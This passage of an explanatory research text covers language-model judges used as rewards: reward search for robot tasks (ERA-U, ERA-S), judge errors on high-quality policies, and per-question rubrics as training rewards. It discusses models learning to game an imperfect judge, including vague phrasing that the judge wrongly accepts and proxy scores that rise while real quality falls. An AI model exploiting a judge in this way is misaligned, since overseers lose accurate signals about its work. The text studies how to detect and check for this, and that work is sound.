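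The researchers then tried to improve RDA by testing 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. They stopped at one that beat RDA's success rate by 0.21, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. This method, ERA-U, differs from RDA in five ways. For example, the language model explains each reward's design before it writes the code, and the search keeps the previous winner unless a new candidate beats it. The judge also receives numerical data about the robot's state, which fits the finding from Gran Turismo that a judge with numbers does better than one with video alone. ERA-S is the same method except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's signal instead of using the judge.

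ERA-S ranked first across all 21 tasks, and ERA-U ranked second. The paper also states that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method except REvolve, which seems to conflict with second place but probably means that ERA-U's lead over REvolve is too small to be conclusive. ERA-S and ERA-U kept their positions when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

ERA-S and ERA-U differ in only one setting, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of how much a search loses by relying on a judge. On the 20 tasks where scores differed between methods, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, and they tied for first on one. The benchmark's signal therefore still helps, but a good search procedure can make up for much of the loss when that signal is missing.

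ERA-U still depends partly on the benchmark, because the researchers used benchmark scores to choose among the 24 configurations, although the method never receives the score during a search. The results on the other tasks suggest that someone with a new task and no metric can use the finished method, but they could not repeat the process that produced it. The ranking also measures only the benchmark score. Neither ERA method consistently produced policies that both succeeded and moved naturally on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

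### Where the judge was least reliable

The same paper compared the judge's ratings of task completion with the benchmark score and with human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. The judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings on poor policies and slightly closer on middling ones, but on good policies they differed from it by about 0.42 on average.

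Some differences from the benchmark would be justified, such as a low rating for backward hopping. But people who rated the same kinds of clips stayed much closer to the benchmark at the top of the range, so at least part of the judge's larger gap there is probably error. This error is a problem in later rounds of the search, which have to separate good policies from slightly better ones after early rounds have mostly separated those that work from those that don't. A search that keeps the highest-rated policy each round will also tend to keep policies that the judge overrates.

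The judge had also rated the clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some of the task descriptions were wrong. The researchers therefore caution against using current models' feedback as the only oversight of a self-improving system. They recommend checking whether a judge can observe the outcome that matters and whether its ratings follow the intended goal, and someone other than the judge needs to do both checks.

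### Rubrics for answers that no program can check

Language models raise the same problem outside robotics. Developers reward models directly for correct sums and for code that passes tests, because a program can check both, but no program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and suitably cautious. A judge can rate the reply from 1 to 10, but a judge asked only for a single number has to decide which qualities matter.

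Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a separate list of criteria, or *rubric*, for every question. A strong language model writes each rubric from a reference answer. The rubric has between 7 and 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The simplest way to form a reward is to have the judge mark each item as met or not, and then take a weighted average:

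$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 otherwise. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the answer avoids them. If a rubric has one item of each kind and an answer misses only the important item, the reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. If a rubric has a single item that a program can check, the formula reduces to a pass-or-fail metric.

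In the second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to set the weights. This version worked best overall. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains for a small, 7-billion-parameter model. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

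Part of the gain comes from the reference answers. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
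| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, against 31.7% for a judge with a reference answer, which looks like a tie, although Gunjal and colleagues describe the method as significantly better. Rubrics did clearly better when the model that wrote them had a reference answer to work from, and were then about as good as rubrics that people wrote. This saves expert time, but the method, like LEARN-Opt, still has to be given a standard. Here, an expert or a stronger model has to supply a good answer to each question.

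Rubrics can also work alongside coded checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using coded checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones outperformed using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that a check on the final answer would miss.

### Training against the judge

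A reward search puts limited optimisation pressure on its judge, because it only uses the judge to choose among a few dozen policies. Rubric training applies more. For each of about 20,000 questions, the model writes 16 answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague sentence as meeting a criterion, training will make such sentences more common. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with learned reward models, whose scores kept rising after real quality had started to fall.

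The published results do not show how much of this happened with rubrics. GPT-4o mini judged answers during training and also graded the HealthBench answers afterwards. The physicians' criteria differed from the training rubrics in the main experiment, but phrasing that GPT-4o mini wrongly accepts could raise both the training reward and the HealthBench score. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because it has an answer key. The gain there was much smaller, but it suggests that the models did learn something real. However, GPQA-Diamond tests science questions with definite answers, and rubrics are meant for other kinds of questions.

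Gunjal and colleagues tested the judges on about 3,000 pairs, each with an answer that medical practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and helped small judges most. But the altered answers did not come from a model trained to get past the judge. Wen and colleagues' detector also caught planted flaws much more easily than flaws that emerged in training. A stronger test would have physicians review the trained model's highest-scoring answers and count how many of the criteria the judge marked as met were actually met.
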